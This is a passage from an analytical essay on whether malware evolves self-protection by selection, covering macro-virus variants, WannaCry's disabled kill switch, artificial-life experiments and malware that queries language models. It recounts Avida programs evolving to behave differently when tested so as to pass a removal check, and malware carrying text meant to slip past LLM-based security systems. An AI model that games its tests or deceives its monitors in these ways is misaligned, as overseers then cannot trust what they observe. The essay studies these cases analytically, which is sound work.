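It is much harder to show that some forms spread better because of their changes. The best available record is the WildList, the monthly list that Vlachos and colleagues used. *PC Viruses in the Wild* (Wells, 1998) gives the list for December 1998, with reports from 46 contributors, and can be compared with Wells's February edition. This table shows how many contributors reported each form.

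| Virus | Form | February 1998 | December 1998 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NPAD | Original | 28 | 30 |
| NPAD | Most widely reported variant (D) | 3 | 3 |
| DZT | Original, with two macros | 7 | 6 |
| DZT | One macro (B) | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| Rapi | Original | 6 | 7 |
| Rapi | Each reduced form | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| Johnny | Original | 9 | 10 |
| Johnny | Reduced form (A1) | 2 | 0 |

In all four families the original was far ahead in both months. Of roughly 200 variants of NPAD, only ten besides the original appear on the December list, and nine of those had a single contributor each. The list shows no sign that any of these changes gave a virus a large advantage. This is expected for NPAD, whose payload rarely ran, so breaking it would have brought little benefit.

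The originals also had a head start, however. A changed form starts in one document, when the original may already be in thousands, so the changed form could spread faster and still be rare. Change over time is a better guide, and the changed forms in the table did not gain on their parents. But ten months is short, and the one clear decline may not be real. Between the two editions, Wells began asking contributors to withdraw a virus after about six months without a sighting, instead of a year and a half. A colleague had also taken over from one of the two people who had reported Johnny's reduced form.

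The list does not count infections, and some successful variants may be missing from it. If a contributor's scanner could not tell a damaged copy from the original, the report was probably recorded under the original's name. Researchers deliberately grouped the forms of CAP under one name, because its macros could change in so many ways that Bontchev thought it would be "plain silly" to treat every combination as a separate variant. A form of CAP with an accidental advantage could therefore have become the most common one without appearing separately on the list.

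In a few families, more contributors reported a later form than an earlier one. In December, seven reported Lunch.B and only one reported Lunch.A. Showoff's C form led its A form by six to four in February, but by December the A form led by eight to six. That reversal is a reason not to read much into a small lead. Wells does not say whether these later forms arose by accident or somebody wrote them, and the letters in their names do not show which form descended from which.

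The idea that some accidental changes helped macro viruses spread is therefore only an inference, though a reasonable one, because a virus that a scanner misses should spread more than one it catches. But nobody seems to have measured the advantage, and where the list separates an altered form from its known parent, the parent is ahead.

### Losses, escapes and one possible gain

Most of the accidental changes removed something. This could help a virus if the lost part gave it away, but it could also remove a defence. CAP's author included two empty macros to hide the virus by disabling Word commands that a user might need to find it. All of CAP's spreading code was in a single macro, so an accident could easily have produced a copy that still spread but was easier to find. The macros that Rapi lost included two linked to Word's menu commands for macros and customisation. Many viruses interfered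 with such commands to hide themselves, and if Rapi did the same, its stable form had lost a defence.

Accidental changes could also make a virus harder to recognise and so protect it, but probably only temporarily. When Bontchev's scanner found an unfamiliar form, it was supposed to prompt the user to send in a sample, so that the company could add the new form. Chess also advised antivirus companies to look for the part of a virus that does the spreading. An accidental change could not easily hide a virus from such a scanner, because damage to that part would often stop the virus from spreading.

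Word 97 changed viruses more substantially without anyone rewriting them. It used a new macro language and automatically translated the macros in older documents, including viruses. Bontchev's *The "Pros" and "Cons" of WordBasic Virus Upconversion* counts each translated virus as a new one, because the translated code was so different that scanners needed new ways to detect it. Just before the release, Microsoft added a check that refused to translate some common viruses, but many people already had test versions without it. Viruses translated by a test version could also spread on computers with the finished program, because the program checked for them only when translating macros. Wazzu was one of the viruses the check stopped, but four contributors reported a translated Wazzu in December 1998, so a test version had probably produced it.

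The translated Wazzu could spread in a version of Word where the original could not, and it could have arisen without a virus writer. But it did not replace the original, which 27 contributors reported in the same month. Bontchev found only five translated viruses reliably in circulation in June 1998. He thinks the number was low because many organisations were slow to adopt Word 97 and Microsoft's protections helped. The translation was also unlike a copying error, because Microsoft's programmers had designed the translator to turn working macros into working macros for the new version.

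ScanProt's macros are the closest thing to a new defence that a virus acquired by accident. Some copies of Cebu contained antivirus macros in place of some of their own and could still spread. If a virus had snatched a working version of ScanProt, it might have removed Concept from the computers it reached, much as Netsky removed its rivals, but without anyone intending it. Neither Bontchev nor Muttik says that a snatched ScanProt ever worked this way, or that it helped a virus spread. Even if it did, Microsoft's programmers had written the code that recognised Concept, and the accident would only have moved that code into a virus.

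CAP shows how a tolerance for accidents could help a virus without any selection among its copies. Bontchev attributes its success partly to the trouble most antivirus programs had removing it, and one reason for that trouble was that its set of macros varied so much. Some of this variation came from snatching and damage, which every copy could survive because of how the author had built the virus. Bontchev also gives two reasons unrelated to accidents: CAP worked in every language version of Word, and it lacked a symptom that often gave macro viruses away.

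Chess expected that the most significant new viruses would still be those that people wrote on purpose, and that accidental evolution would mainly add to the number of variants. The December 1998 list fits this forecast. Its five most widely reported macro viruses were the A forms of Concept, CAP, NPAD, Wazzu and Laroux (an Excel virus), and the A form is usually the first that researchers named.

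Accidental change also became less common as people moved to newer software. Muttik wrote in October 1999 that corruption was very rare in Office 97, and that most viruses written for it kept all their code in one piece, so they had no separate parts to lose. By then, users' edits had become the most common source of new variants.

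## Was the surviving form of WannaCry selected?

Altered copies of the worm WannaCry overtook the original, whereas no record clearly shows an altered macro virus doing so. WannaCry broke out on 12 May 2017 and reached over 200,000 computers in 150 countries. By late 2018, nearly every attempt to spread it that the security company Sophos blocked involved an altered copy.

### Three parts and one domain

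WannaCry spread using EternalBlue, an attack on a flaw in Windows file sharing. EternalBlue allegedly came from the US National Security Agency. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had stolen and leaked it, and Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw two months before the outbreak. An infected computer scanned its own network and random internet addresses for vulnerable machines and sent the worm's file to any it found.

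The second part was the kill switch. A new copy first tried to connect to a web domain with a long, meaningless name, and it stopped if the connection succeeded. Otherwise it spread further and started the third part, the payload, which encrypted the owner's files and demanded $300 in Bitcoin.

Nobody owned the domain at first, so the connection failed and the worm kept running. In *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks*, Marcus Hutchins (2017) describes running a copy that afternoon, noticing the domain and registering it. The domain cost $10.69, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#WannaCry Roars Back After Killing the Kill Switch*. Hutchins routinely registered domains used by malware to count infected machines, and did not know that this would stop the worm. An employee told him that the registration had set off the encryption. Hutchins then ran the worm with the domain reachable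 and again with it blocked, and it encrypted his test files only when the domain was blocked.

Nobody knows for certain why the worm's developers included the check. They may have wanted a way to stop the worm, but Hutchins thinks it was a badly planned attempt to prevent analysis. Researchers often run malware in a sandbox, an isolated test system, and some sandboxes answer every web request, even for domains that do not exist. An answer from a domain that nobody owned would suggest that the worm was in a sandbox. The Necurs malware made a similar check with five random names. WannaCry always used the same name, so registering it made every copy with internet access behave as if it were in a sandbox.

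### What Sophos counted

In *WannaCry Aftershock*, Peter Mackenzie of Sophos studied the 5,140,172 infection attempts that the company's software blocked between 1 October and 31 December 2018. WannaCry does not scramble its own code, so every attempt should have delivered the same file, but Mackenzie found 12,481 different files.

| Files, most common first | Share of blocked attempts |
| --- | --- |
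| The most common file | 29% |
| Top 3 | 50.1% |
| Top 10 | 66.7% |
| Top 476 | 98.8% |
| The other 12,005, each seen fewer than 100 times | about 1.2% |

The original file turned up only 40 times, few enough that Mackenzie thought people testing it might account for all of them.

Mackenzie obtained 2,725 of the files, which together made up 97.8% of the blocked attempts. All of them ignored the kill switch, and in all of them the archive that held the encryption programs was damaged. He ran a selection, including the ten most common, and none encrypted anything. This explained why so many computers were still spreading WannaCry while nobody complained of losing files.

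Someone had uploaded the most common file to VirusTotal on 14 May 2017, two days after the outbreak began. Matt Suiche examined it that day and reported in *WannaCry* (2017) that it had no working kill switch and could spread but not encrypt files. No users of the antivirus company Kaspersky had encountered it yet. From June, the Japanese internet company IIJ recorded a variant of the same kind on its honeypots, decoy machines that attract attacks.

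### The case for selection

An infected computer sent out the worm's file unchanged, so altered copies passed their alterations on. Once Hutchins had registered the domain, the alterations also strongly affected how many new copies each copy produced. On a computer with internet access, the original stopped at once, while a copy that ignored the kill switch kept attacking other machines.

Domain registration stopped other variants too. On 14 May, Suiche registered the domain used by a new variant whose kill switch and payload both worked. He reported that this had stopped about 10,000 machines in 76 countries from spreading it. Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reports that the company registered another variant's domain the next day and saw about one connection a second. Copies with a working check stopped whenever someone took control of the domain, and Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry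 kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) argues that someone was bound to do so, because researchers often register such domains. The original would probably be halted again if the outbreak were repeated.

The damaged payload could also have helped. A ransom note alerts the owner to the infection, and a sensible owner then wipes the machine or has it wiped. Without the encryption, as Mackenzie points out, the worm can stay on a network and draw little attention. Macro viruses might have gained a similar advantage by losing a conspicuous payload.

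WannaCry also skipped computers that already had it, including those infected with an altered copy, so a harmless copy that arrived first kept the original out. Computer Weekly's *WannaCry variants accidentally protecting against WannaCry* compares this to a vaccine. Mackenzie warns against relying on this protection, because a computer that can catch the harmless form lacks a patch it badly needs.

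### How fast an advantage adds up

A small advantage can change which form is common surprisingly quickly. Suppose there is one altered copy for every 1,000 originals, and the number of altered copies grows faster by s = 0.1 per day, or roughly 10%. The odds, meaning the number of altered copies for each original, then follow

odds(t) = odds(0) · e^(st)

The two forms are equally common when e^(st) reaches 1,000, so t = ln(1,000) / 0.1, or about 69 days. (If the 10% is added once a day instead of continuously, the answer is about 72 days.)

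| Day | Altered copies per 1,000 originals | Altered copies' share of the total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 23 | 10 | 1% |
| 46 | 100 | 9% |
| 69 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 92 | 10,000 | 91% |
| 115 | 100,000 | 99% |

The altered form seems rare for weeks and then takes over within about a month and a half. Its odds against the original grow tenfold every 23 days, so the starting odds matter less than one might expect. If there were one altered copy among 200,000 originals, the two forms would be equally common after 122 days.

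These starting odds and this advantage are assumptions, but they can be compared with Sophos's figures. The Sophos count began about 505 days after the upload to VirusTotal. From starting odds of one in 1,000, an advantage of 1.4% a day would have brought the altered copies level with the original in that time. Sophos recorded about 128,500 attempts by altered copies for every attempt by the original, a ratio that an advantage of 3.7% a day would have produced.

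On computers with internet access, the real advantage was much larger, because the original could not spread from them at all. But Suiche notes in *WannaCry the largest ransom ware infection in history* that many internal networks have no internet access. The original could not reach the domain from those networks, so it went on spreading there.

The formula does not explain why one form grows faster. An operator who kept releasing the altered file would produce a similar curve. That seems unlikely here, because Sophos' *The WannaCry hangover* reports that, as far as the company knows, WannaCry was updated and released again only twice, within days of the outbreak. Mirai, by contrast, depended on operators who kept starting new infections.

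### People made the variants

Mackenzie concluded that someone had altered the finished file by hand, without access to the source code, and so was probably not one of the original authors. Suiche had already reached the same view about the 14 May file, because its internal layout matched the original's too closely for a rebuilt program. Infosecurity Magazine quotes a similar judgement from the security company Proofpoint. Sophos thinks "someone (or possibly several someones)" was responsible.

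Whoever made the changes probably knew what had stopped the worm. It had been widely reported by then, and on 13 May Hutchins had publicly warned that the worm's makers could remove the check and try again. The domain that Check Point registered also begins with "ayylmao", an internet joke, which is very unlikely to have arisen from a copying error.

An accident could have broken the kill switch, as it could have broken one of Stuxnet's limits. But Mackenzie found four methods of getting round it, and the first examples appeared within two days of Hutchins registering the domain, so someone almost certainly disabled it deliberately. Selection then explains why copies without a working kill switch became so common. WannaCry resembles the invented worm, which hobbyists altered and selection then acted on, except that at least one person who altered WannaCry understood what the change would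 do.

### Was the damaged payload selected too?

The evidence is much weaker for the payload. Mackenzie found that the three most common files contained the same damaged archive and differed only in how someone had disabled the kill switch. Three separate accidents would almost never cause identical damage, so the damage probably happened once, before anyone made the three versions. One person may have made all three.

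The two losses therefore spread together, and it is hard to tell whether the second one helped. These are the combinations that researchers reported:

| | Payload works | Payload damaged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kill switch works | The original, and the variant that Suiche stopped on 14 May | None reported |
| Kill switch disabled | None reported | All 2,725 files that Mackenzie analysed |

The useful comparison would be between the two forms in the bottom row. If copies that ignored the kill switch and still encrypted files had circulated and then died out, that would be good evidence that a damaged payload helped the other copies survive. But Mackenzie would have found the same thing in 2018 if nobody had released such a copy. The damaged payload may have hitchhiked on the disabled kill switch, as some of Mirai's mistakes did on its useful code.

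Mackenzie does not say whether all 2,725 files had the same damage. The case for selection would be far stronger if the payload had broken in different ways in several unrelated lineages and all of those lineages had spread widely.

Nobody has established how the payload was damaged. Suiche thought it was most likely a temporary mistake by the attackers and expected them to correct it. Someone might also have disabled the encryption on purpose, for example to test the worm more safely. Suiche lists the damaged file at the same length as the original, 3,723,264 bytes, so it had not been cut short. The encryption component that the worm drops takes up 3,514,368 of those bytes, or about 94%, so a random error in the file would very probably have hit it. This makes an accident plausible but doesn't show that there was one.

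The most common file may also owe its lead to luck. It was among the first without a kill switch, and because WannaCry skips infected machines, a file that reaches a computer early keeps later ones out. If a slightly better variant had been released a month later, many of the vulnerable computers would already have been infected. As with Stuxnet's March variant, a large lead over close relatives does not show that a file was better at spreading. Selection probably explains why WannaCry lost its kill switch, but an early start may explain why this file, with its particular damage, became the most common.

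### Attempts are not infections

Sophos counted attempts to infect its customers' computers. One infected machine can make thousands of attempts, and a machine on a network without Sophos customers may never be counted. The total also depends on how many customers Sophos has, which is one reason Mackenzie gives for treating the rise to 4.3 million attempts in August 2019 with caution.

More seriously, Sophos never sees original copies that reach the domain, because they stop before attacking anyone. The original could therefore be on many computers and still be nearly absent from the count. Jamie Hankins, who registered the domain with Hutchins, told an interviewer that the kill switch had prevented about 60 million "ransomware detonations" in June 2019 alone. That figure presumably counts runs of the program, and one computer could account for many of them, but Mackenzie infers that thousands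 of machines may still have had the original.

Sophos warns that the original could become dangerous again if the domains lapsed. *Characteristics of Cyber-Attacks on Medical Imaging Devices* (2018) mentions an earlier attempt by hackers to restart the outbreak by knocking the domain offline with a Mirai botnet. Disabling the kill switch is an advantage only while somebody keeps the domain running.

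*WannaCry Two Years Later* (2019), by the security company Armis, estimates that 145,000 machines were infected, compared with an earlier estimate of 240,000 for 2017. The worm picks internet addresses at random and spends about 1.5 seconds on each attempt, so one machine would make about 57,600 attempts a day, spread over 4.3 billion possible addresses. With 145,000 infected machines, a single honeypot address would receive about two attempts a day, so the rate of attacks on a set of honeypots gives a rough count of attackers. But Armis counted only machines that were attacking the internet and delivering the worm's file, which again leaves out most of the silent originals.

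More recent figures have the same limits. According to Kaspersky's *IT threat evolution in Q1 2026. Non-mobile statistics* (2026), 5.87% of the users it protected from ransomware between January and March had encountered WannaCry. In the next quarter the share was 7.14%, or about 5,100 of 71,860 users, and WannaCry ranked second in Kaspersky's *IT threat evolution in Q2 2026. Non-mobile statistics* (2026). The only other named family in the top ten was Virlock, another old program that copies itself. WannaCry's share may have risen only because other ransomware reached fewer people. Kaspersky counted users attacked, not machines infected, and did not separate the original from its variants, so the figures show that WannaCry persists nine years after the outbreak but not which form is doing best.

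### Are the rare files copying errors?

Most of the 12,481 files were very rare. The 12,005 files outside the top 476 averaged about five blocked attempts each. SiliconANGLE (2019) reports that Sophos saw 6,963 different files in August 2019, of which 5,555 were new. That is about 180 new files a day, too many for anyone to have made by hand.

Copying errors are a reasonable explanation. Changing a single byte makes a different file, and most errors would fall in the payload, which the altered copies no longer needed. Ordinary machine code breaks easily when changed, but by then about 94% of WannaCry's file could change without stopping the worm. In this respect it resembled NPAD, the macro virus whose payload rarely ran.

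However, other causes could produce the same numbers. A virus like Pinfi, which infected worms, could have added its own code to WannaCry files. Someone could also have used a program to generate variants. Researchers would have to compare the files byte by byte to tell these causes from copying errors. Small scattered differences would suggest copying errors, while the same extra block in many files would suggest a second virus or such a program. Mackenzie does not report such a comparison.

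His sample does include many files that Sophos saw only once, and all of these had lost both the kill switch and a working payload. If a copying error had disabled the original's kill switch, the copy would most likely still have had a working payload. None of the files did, so there is no sign that an error ever disabled the kill switch, as the editors did by hand.

There is also little sign that the rare files had any advantage. If new fingerprints had helped the worm past many scanners, we would expect some of the new files to become common. Yet ten files accounted for two-thirds of the attempts in late 2018, and eleven for most of them in August 2019. A file that appears five times may not have infected five computers, because one infected machine could have sent it to the same neighbour repeatedly. If the rare files are copying errors, they vary a great deal, but there is so far no evidence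 of selection among them.

### Was this self-protection?

WannaCry became harder to stop because it lost some of its functions. The damaged payload counts as self-protection, because a worm that shows no ransom note is harder to notice. It is less certain that the damaged copies spread for this reason.

The kill switch is a more awkward case. Ignoring it did not hide the worm or make it harder to remove from a computer. It removed a limit on the worm's spread, and selection should be expected to remove built-in limits such as Stuxnet's final date. But if Hutchins is right about the check's purpose, it was itself a defence, meant to keep the worm from running in front of analysts. The altered copies lost that protection and could run in a sandbox where the original would have refused to. The check had been useful to the worm, or at least harmless, until one person bought the domain. It then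 stopped copies with internet access, and selection favoured copies without the check.

Other copies of WannaCry leave an infected computer alone, and this is the one feature that protects the surviving files from rivals. The worm already had it when its creators released it on 12 May.

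## What would malware need in order to evolve defences by itself?

People edited WannaCry, and selection then made the edited copies common. For a worm to gain a defence that nobody wrote, its copies would have to develop useful differences without human help. At the 2008 Virus Bulletin conference, Iliopoulos and colleagues described what that would require.

### Changing looks and changing behaviour

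Malware changed its appearance far more than its behaviour. Even metamorphic viruses, which rewrite their own code, only swap instructions for different ones that do the same job. Antivirus companies began to use behaviour-based detection, which watches what programs do. All copies of a metamorphic virus behave the same way, so none is better at escaping this kind of detection, and selection has nothing new to keep.

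If the copies behaved differently, a few might get past the rule by chance and become the parents of the next generation. Iliopoulos and colleagues predicted that behaviour-based detection "would quickly become ineffective" if malware could evolve in this way. They expected the survivors to resemble harmless programs, because antivirus companies avoid rules that might block legitimate software. Some biological viruses similarly make proteins that imitate those of the immune system. In 2008, however, the researchers knew of only a few failed attempts at such malware, including one called Zellome.

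Iliopoulos and colleagues argued that time would not be a problem, because computer viruses could go through 31,500 generations within weeks. That is about how many generations *E. coli* bacteria took to evolve the ability to feed on citrate in a long-running experiment. To match this in four weeks, a virus would need a new generation about every 77 seconds. A fast worm might manage this at the start of an outbreak, when vulnerable machines are easy to find. Later, a new copy often has to wait until somebody cleans an infected machine or connects a new machine. At one generation a week, 31,500 generations would take about 600 years.

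### How much damage can a program survive?

A change is neutral if the program still works as well as before. Neutral changes matter because many improvements need several steps, and a lineage that survives one harmless change may later receive another that makes the two useful together. Iliopoulos and colleagues say that 10% to 40% of all changes should ideally be neutral for programs to evolve well, and that the proteins of living things fall in this range. In x86 code, the ordinary machine code for PC processors, changes are neutral in only "fractions of a percent of the code".

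Other researchers have found much higher figures. *Software Mutational Robustness* (2012) reports that on average 36.8% of random changes to ordinary software were neutral, and that no program scored below 21.2%. However, these changes deleted, copied or swapped whole instructions or statements, and a program counted as working if it still passed its tests, which can miss damage. A copying error changes bits inside an instruction. This can turn it into a different instruction, and since x86 instructions vary in length, the processor may misread the ones that follow. The study shows that software is less fragile than people assume, but not that it tolerates copying errors as well as it tolerates these changes.

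An estimate that fits copying errors better comes from Sperl (2010), in *Taking the redpill*, who wrote self-copying Windows programs for experiments in artificial evolution. He compared the density of accumulated changes in a program's working code with the density in its padding, the unused bytes where damage does no harm:

R = ρ(code) / ρ(padding)

If changes are ten times as common in the padding, about nine in ten changes to the code must have been fatal. R came to 11.5% for ordinary machine code and 42% for a code Sperl designed to tolerate damage. The first figure is based on only ten changes. The second contains an error: Sperl reports a padding density of 0.062 for that program but divides by 0.092. Dividing by 0.062 would give an R of about 62%.

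Nobody can therefore say exactly how brittle machine code is. The uncertainty turns out to matter less than one might expect.

### How often would a useful change appear?

Suppose a worm has five million copies, about the scale of Conficker, and each copy produces one new copy a week for ten years. That makes 2.6 billion copies. The other figures in this table are also assumptions. The first column describes a worm in ordinary machine code, and the second describes a worm in a damage-tolerant code that makes far more copying errors.

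| | Ordinary code | Damage-tolerant code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of copies with a flaw | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Flawed copies in ten years | 2,600 | 2,600,000 |
| Share of flaws that are harmless | 0.5% | 30% |
| Harmless flaws in ten years | 13 | 780,000 |
| Share of harmless flaws that are useful | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Useful flaws in ten years | 0.000013 | 0.78 |

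At the first rate, one useful change would take about 770,000 years on average. This fits the fact that no new defence has been reported in Conficker since its authors stopped updating it.

The second worm produces 60,000 times as many useful changes. Its greater tolerance for damage accounts for a factor of 60, and its more frequent copying errors for the other 1,000. Even if the first worm tolerated damage as well as the average program in the 2012 study, it would produce only about 0.001 useful changes in ten years, so accurate copying is the bigger obstacle. In *Imitation of Life*, Sperl (2011) calls the natural error rate of computers negligible, and his programs had to introduce changes into their own copies. Macro viruses did not need to do this, because Word often garbled them and they could survive the damage.

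The least certain figure is the share of harmless flaws that are useful. It must be higher for traits a worm can gain by losing something. There may be many ways to break a check like WannaCry's kill switch, but almost none to produce a list of antivirus companies. If one harmless flaw in a thousand were useful, the first worm would still have only about a 1.3% chance of a useful change in ten years.

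A useful change can also die out through bad luck while it is still rare. By a standard result in population genetics, a new variant that leaves 10% more offspring than average in a population of steady size has roughly an 18% chance of founding a lasting lineage. If each useful change in the second worm has that chance, the expected number falls from 0.78 to about 0.14 that last.

Defences that need two changes, neither of which helps alone, are much less likely to evolve. If the first change brings no advantage and only one copy of the worm carries it at any time, the chance that the second change follows within ten years is about one in six million, even for the damage-tolerant worm. Evolution can produce complicated things, but far more easily when the intermediate steps are also useful.

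### What evolved in built environments

Researchers have bred programs in special environments since about 1990, when Steen Rasmussen created CoreWorld, a simulated computer that occasionally made errors when it copied a program. According to Sperl, nearly every error was fatal, and the programs did not evolve as Rasmussen had hoped. Thomas Ray blamed the programming language, so for his own simulated computer, Tierra, he designed one in which a damaged program was much more likely to keep working.

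Ray started Tierra with a program of 80 instructions that did nothing except copy itself. Programs shared limited memory and processor time. When memory filled up, the system removed the oldest programs, and it removed those that had made errors sooner. A program of 45 instructions then appeared that had lost its copying routine and used a neighbour's instead. Ray called such programs parasites. Because they were short, they reproduced quickly while there were enough hosts. Later, programs appeared that parasites could not exploit, and some of these used the parasites' processor time to make copies of their own code.

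Resistance to parasites is a form of self-protection that nobody wrote. It spread because the programs that had it left more copies. Ray set no goal for the programs, so this is much closer to natural selection than anything in the history of worms. But he did choose the language, the error rate and the rule for removing programs, with the aim of making evolution possible.

In Avida, which Christoph Adami and colleagues developed from 1993, researchers can also reward particular abilities. Richard Lenski, Adami and two colleagues gave programs extra processor time for carrying out logical operations on numbers, with the largest reward for the hardest operation. In their 2003 paper, 23 of 50 populations evolved this operation. When only the hardest operation earned a reward, none of another 50 populations evolved it. Iliopoulos and colleagues cite this work to show that complex abilities can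 evolve in days. But the result depended heavily on the researchers' rewards for easier operations, and malware on a computer network gets no such rewards. Some defences can still develop in useful steps, since a blocklist with one name on it is better than none.

Programs in Avida also evolved a defence against a test meant to remove those that copied themselves faster. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, includes one from Charles Ofria, who wanted to study populations that could not evolve faster copying. Whenever a program changed, he tested it in a separate environment and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. This worked at first, but then copying began to speed up. Some programs had evolved to stop copying when they received the test's inputs, so they passed. When Ofria made the test inputs look like the normal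 ones, programs evolved to use the faster method only some of the time, at random, so some slipped through.

If Hutchins is right about WannaCry's kill switch, its creators wrote a check for a purpose similar to that of the check in Ofria's programs. Ofria chose the test his programs faced, but no one wrote their check, which evolved through selection as a way around that test.

Sperl's experiments are closer to real malware because his programs ran directly on Windows, but they only copied themselves within one folder and did not attack other computers. They competed for processor time and disk space, and Sperl added filters that shut down programs that crashed, ran in endless loops or misbehaved in other ways. He stopped his first long run after some hundred generations and found that all the remaining files were identical. A change had broken the code that introduced changes. The offspring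 of this program all worked, while other programs kept producing broken ones, so the unchanging program took over.

When most changes are harmful, a copy that stops changing leaves more working offspring, so selection tends to remove the variation that malware would need to evolve. Sperl restarted the experiment with a filter that deleted identical programs. Antivirus software might have a similar effect in a real outbreak if it removed unchanged copies quickly enough, but unchanged copies of Conficker and WannaCry have lasted for years.

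With the new filter, the programs kept changing. Sperl estimates that they went through 400 to 600 generations, and a sample of 100 differed from the original in 192 places on average. Most of the changes he describes did nothing useful. One let a program use three extra characters in the names of its copies.

In 2011 Sperl reported that after about seven and a half hours, some programs could largely avoid the filter against identical copies. This looks like a defence that evolved against a countermeasure, but Sperl had not examined the programs to find out how they avoided it. Selection by a filter that checks for only one thing is also much simpler than selection by antivirus companies, which change their products in response to what they find.

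Noreen, Murtaza and colleagues (2009), in *Evolvable Malware*, report what they believed to be the first experiment in evolving computer viruses. They described variants of the Bagle worm by 14 features, including the date it stopped working, the text of its emails and the security programs it shut down. A computer then combined and altered these descriptions over 500 generations. Noreen and colleagues chose to measure the fitness of each description by its average resemblance, across the features, to real Bagle samples.

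The starting values came from a library of values that Bagle variants could use, so the experiment mostly rearranged what Bagle's programmers had written, including the list of security programs to shut down. Noreen and colleagues reported that some results, around 50% with a population of 2,000, matched real variants that they had kept out of the fitness test. This shows that the method could reach unfamiliar combinations, but real variants of one family share many features, so finding them is much easier than inventing a new defence.

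Noreen and colleagues scanned evolved files with two antivirus products. AVG missed about 1% and Symantec's product missed 58.9%. Evading scanners was not part of the fitness test, so this evasion cannot be an adaptation to scanners. The researchers did not run the files to check that the unrecognised ones still worked.

### Language models as a source of change

A language model's changes to a program are much more likely than random ones to leave it working, because the model has learned from a great deal of code that people wrote, while random changes do not depend on what the program is for.

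Researchers have tried this in Core War, a game that uses the same kind of language as CoreWorld. Players write small programs that share a simulated computer's memory and try to crash each other, and the last one running wins. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used language models to write and revise the programs, and tested each new one against all its predecessors. The programs became more robust in general, and separate runs produced programs that behaved similarly.

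Programs win this game by surviving, so it is unsurprising that they became better at it. The similarity between separate runs is more interesting because it looks like convergence without a designer, though the runs may not be independent in the sense that mattered for malware families. If they drew on models with similar training, those models could have learned the same tactics from the same human players. The game's rules also exposed every run to the same opponents' tricks.

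### Did malware that rewrites itself work?

In 2025 security companies began to report malware that queries a language model while running. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes several examples, of which PROMPTFLUX, found in early June, is the closest to evolving malware. It tries to copy itself to removable drives and shared network folders. It also has a component written to request new code from Google's Gemini model to help it evade antivirus software. If all of this had worked, PROMPTFLUX could have met the three requirements for selection, with scanners removing the less successful versions.

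However, the author had disabled the function that would have replaced the program's own code, and Google found that the malware could not compromise a victim's computer or network. Google regards the malware as experimental and says it disabled the associated "assets".

Another version prompted the language model every hour to rewrite the whole program while keeping its original payload and the rewriting function. The rewrite was therefore meant to change the program's appearance but not its behaviour, which Iliopoulos and colleagues would have called cryptic variation. The language model served the same purpose as the scrambling code in a polymorphic virus.

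A person also seems to have selected among versions of PROMPTFLUX. Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) reports that its developer uploaded updated versions to VirusTotal, probably to see how well they avoided detection.

PromptLock, ransomware that ESET (2025) announced in August 2025, used a language model to write scripts on the infected computer. Fixed prompts determined what kind of script the model wrote. ESET does not describe any way for a script that worked well on one machine to reach another, and without one, selection could not have improved the scripts over successive infections. A week later, ESET added that the samples closely resembled a prototype from an academic study, which supported its view that PromptLock was a proof of concept and not malware in use.

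One program, PROMPTSTEAL, did reach real victims. APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used it against Ukraine. PROMPTSTEAL got commands from a language model and ran them to collect documents and information about the computer. The model did not rewrite PROMPTSTEAL itself. Google says this was the first time it had seen malware query a language model in live operations, but does not say how much data was stolen. Later samples were better disguised, which Google attributes to continued development by the people behind the malware.

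FRUITSHELL, another program that Google saw in use, had a new kind of defence, which was text meant to get it past security systems that use language models. Its author put the text there, just as Conficker's authors put in their lists of antivirus companies.

Reports from 2026 describe much wider use of AI by attackers, but not malware that evolves. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) still described "early indicators and offensive proofs of concept". By May, the group was describing use on an industrial scale. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, an article on a later edition, describes systems that find weaknesses, write attacks and adjust their tactics according to the results. One of them analysed and exploited weaknesses without human direction. Attackers run these systems as tools, and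 what the systems learn from one attack may improve the next, but the article does not describe copies passing improvements to their offspring.

### Blind variation, design or a third case?

If PROMPTFLUX had worked as its author intended, its changes would best be described as directed variation followed by selection, a third case distinct from blind variation and design. The variation would have been directed because the request was for code that avoids detection. It would not quite have been design, because the author chose the goal but could not foresee any particular version. Scanners could then have determined which versions lasted.

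A language model could put the name of a new security product into a worm without anyone typing it. That would weaken one of the tests used for Conficker, because outside information in a worm has so far been close to proof that a person made the change. Investigators would have to look for the request that led to the change, which a person would still have written.

Directed variation would also remove the shortage of useful changes. Suppose five million copies each received one rewrite a week, one rewrite in ten still worked, and one in a hundred of those helped. That would produce 5,000 useful versions a week, whereas ordinary copying errors in the earlier example produced practically none in ten years. But PROMPTFLUX reached Gemini through a key built into the program, so the company running the model could cut off every copy that shared the key, much as registering one domain halted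 the original WannaCry.

### Why evolving malware has not appeared

None of these reports describes malware in the field that developed a new defence by itself, so the prediction that such malware would defeat behaviour-based detection remains untested 18 years later. Accurate copying and brittle code are among the technical obstacles, but malware writers also have little reason to want malware that evolves. A writer who meets a new detection rule can change the program and test it against scanners the same day, which is faster and more reliable than waiting for useful random changes.

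An evolving worm might also stop doing what its author wanted. Iliopoulos and colleagues thought evolution might usually make such malware harmless, as often happens in biology. WannaCry's most common surviving form could no longer encrypt files, so it could not earn a ransom. An operator who wanted to make money from an evolving worm would have to keep removing the copies that no longer earned any, much as a breeder removes animals with unwanted traits.

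## What can malware show about self-protection without an agent?

There is no well-documented case of malware evolving a new defence outside the laboratory. But Conficker, which had no intelligence or motivation, took over millions of computers and cut them off from help. This weakens a common answer to warnings about AI, that a computer program has no will of its own and so cannot turn against anyone. The philosopher John Searle gave this answer in a 2014 review of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* quotes his argument that superintelligent computers will not rise up and kill us by themselves, because "Such entities have, literally speaking, no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency".

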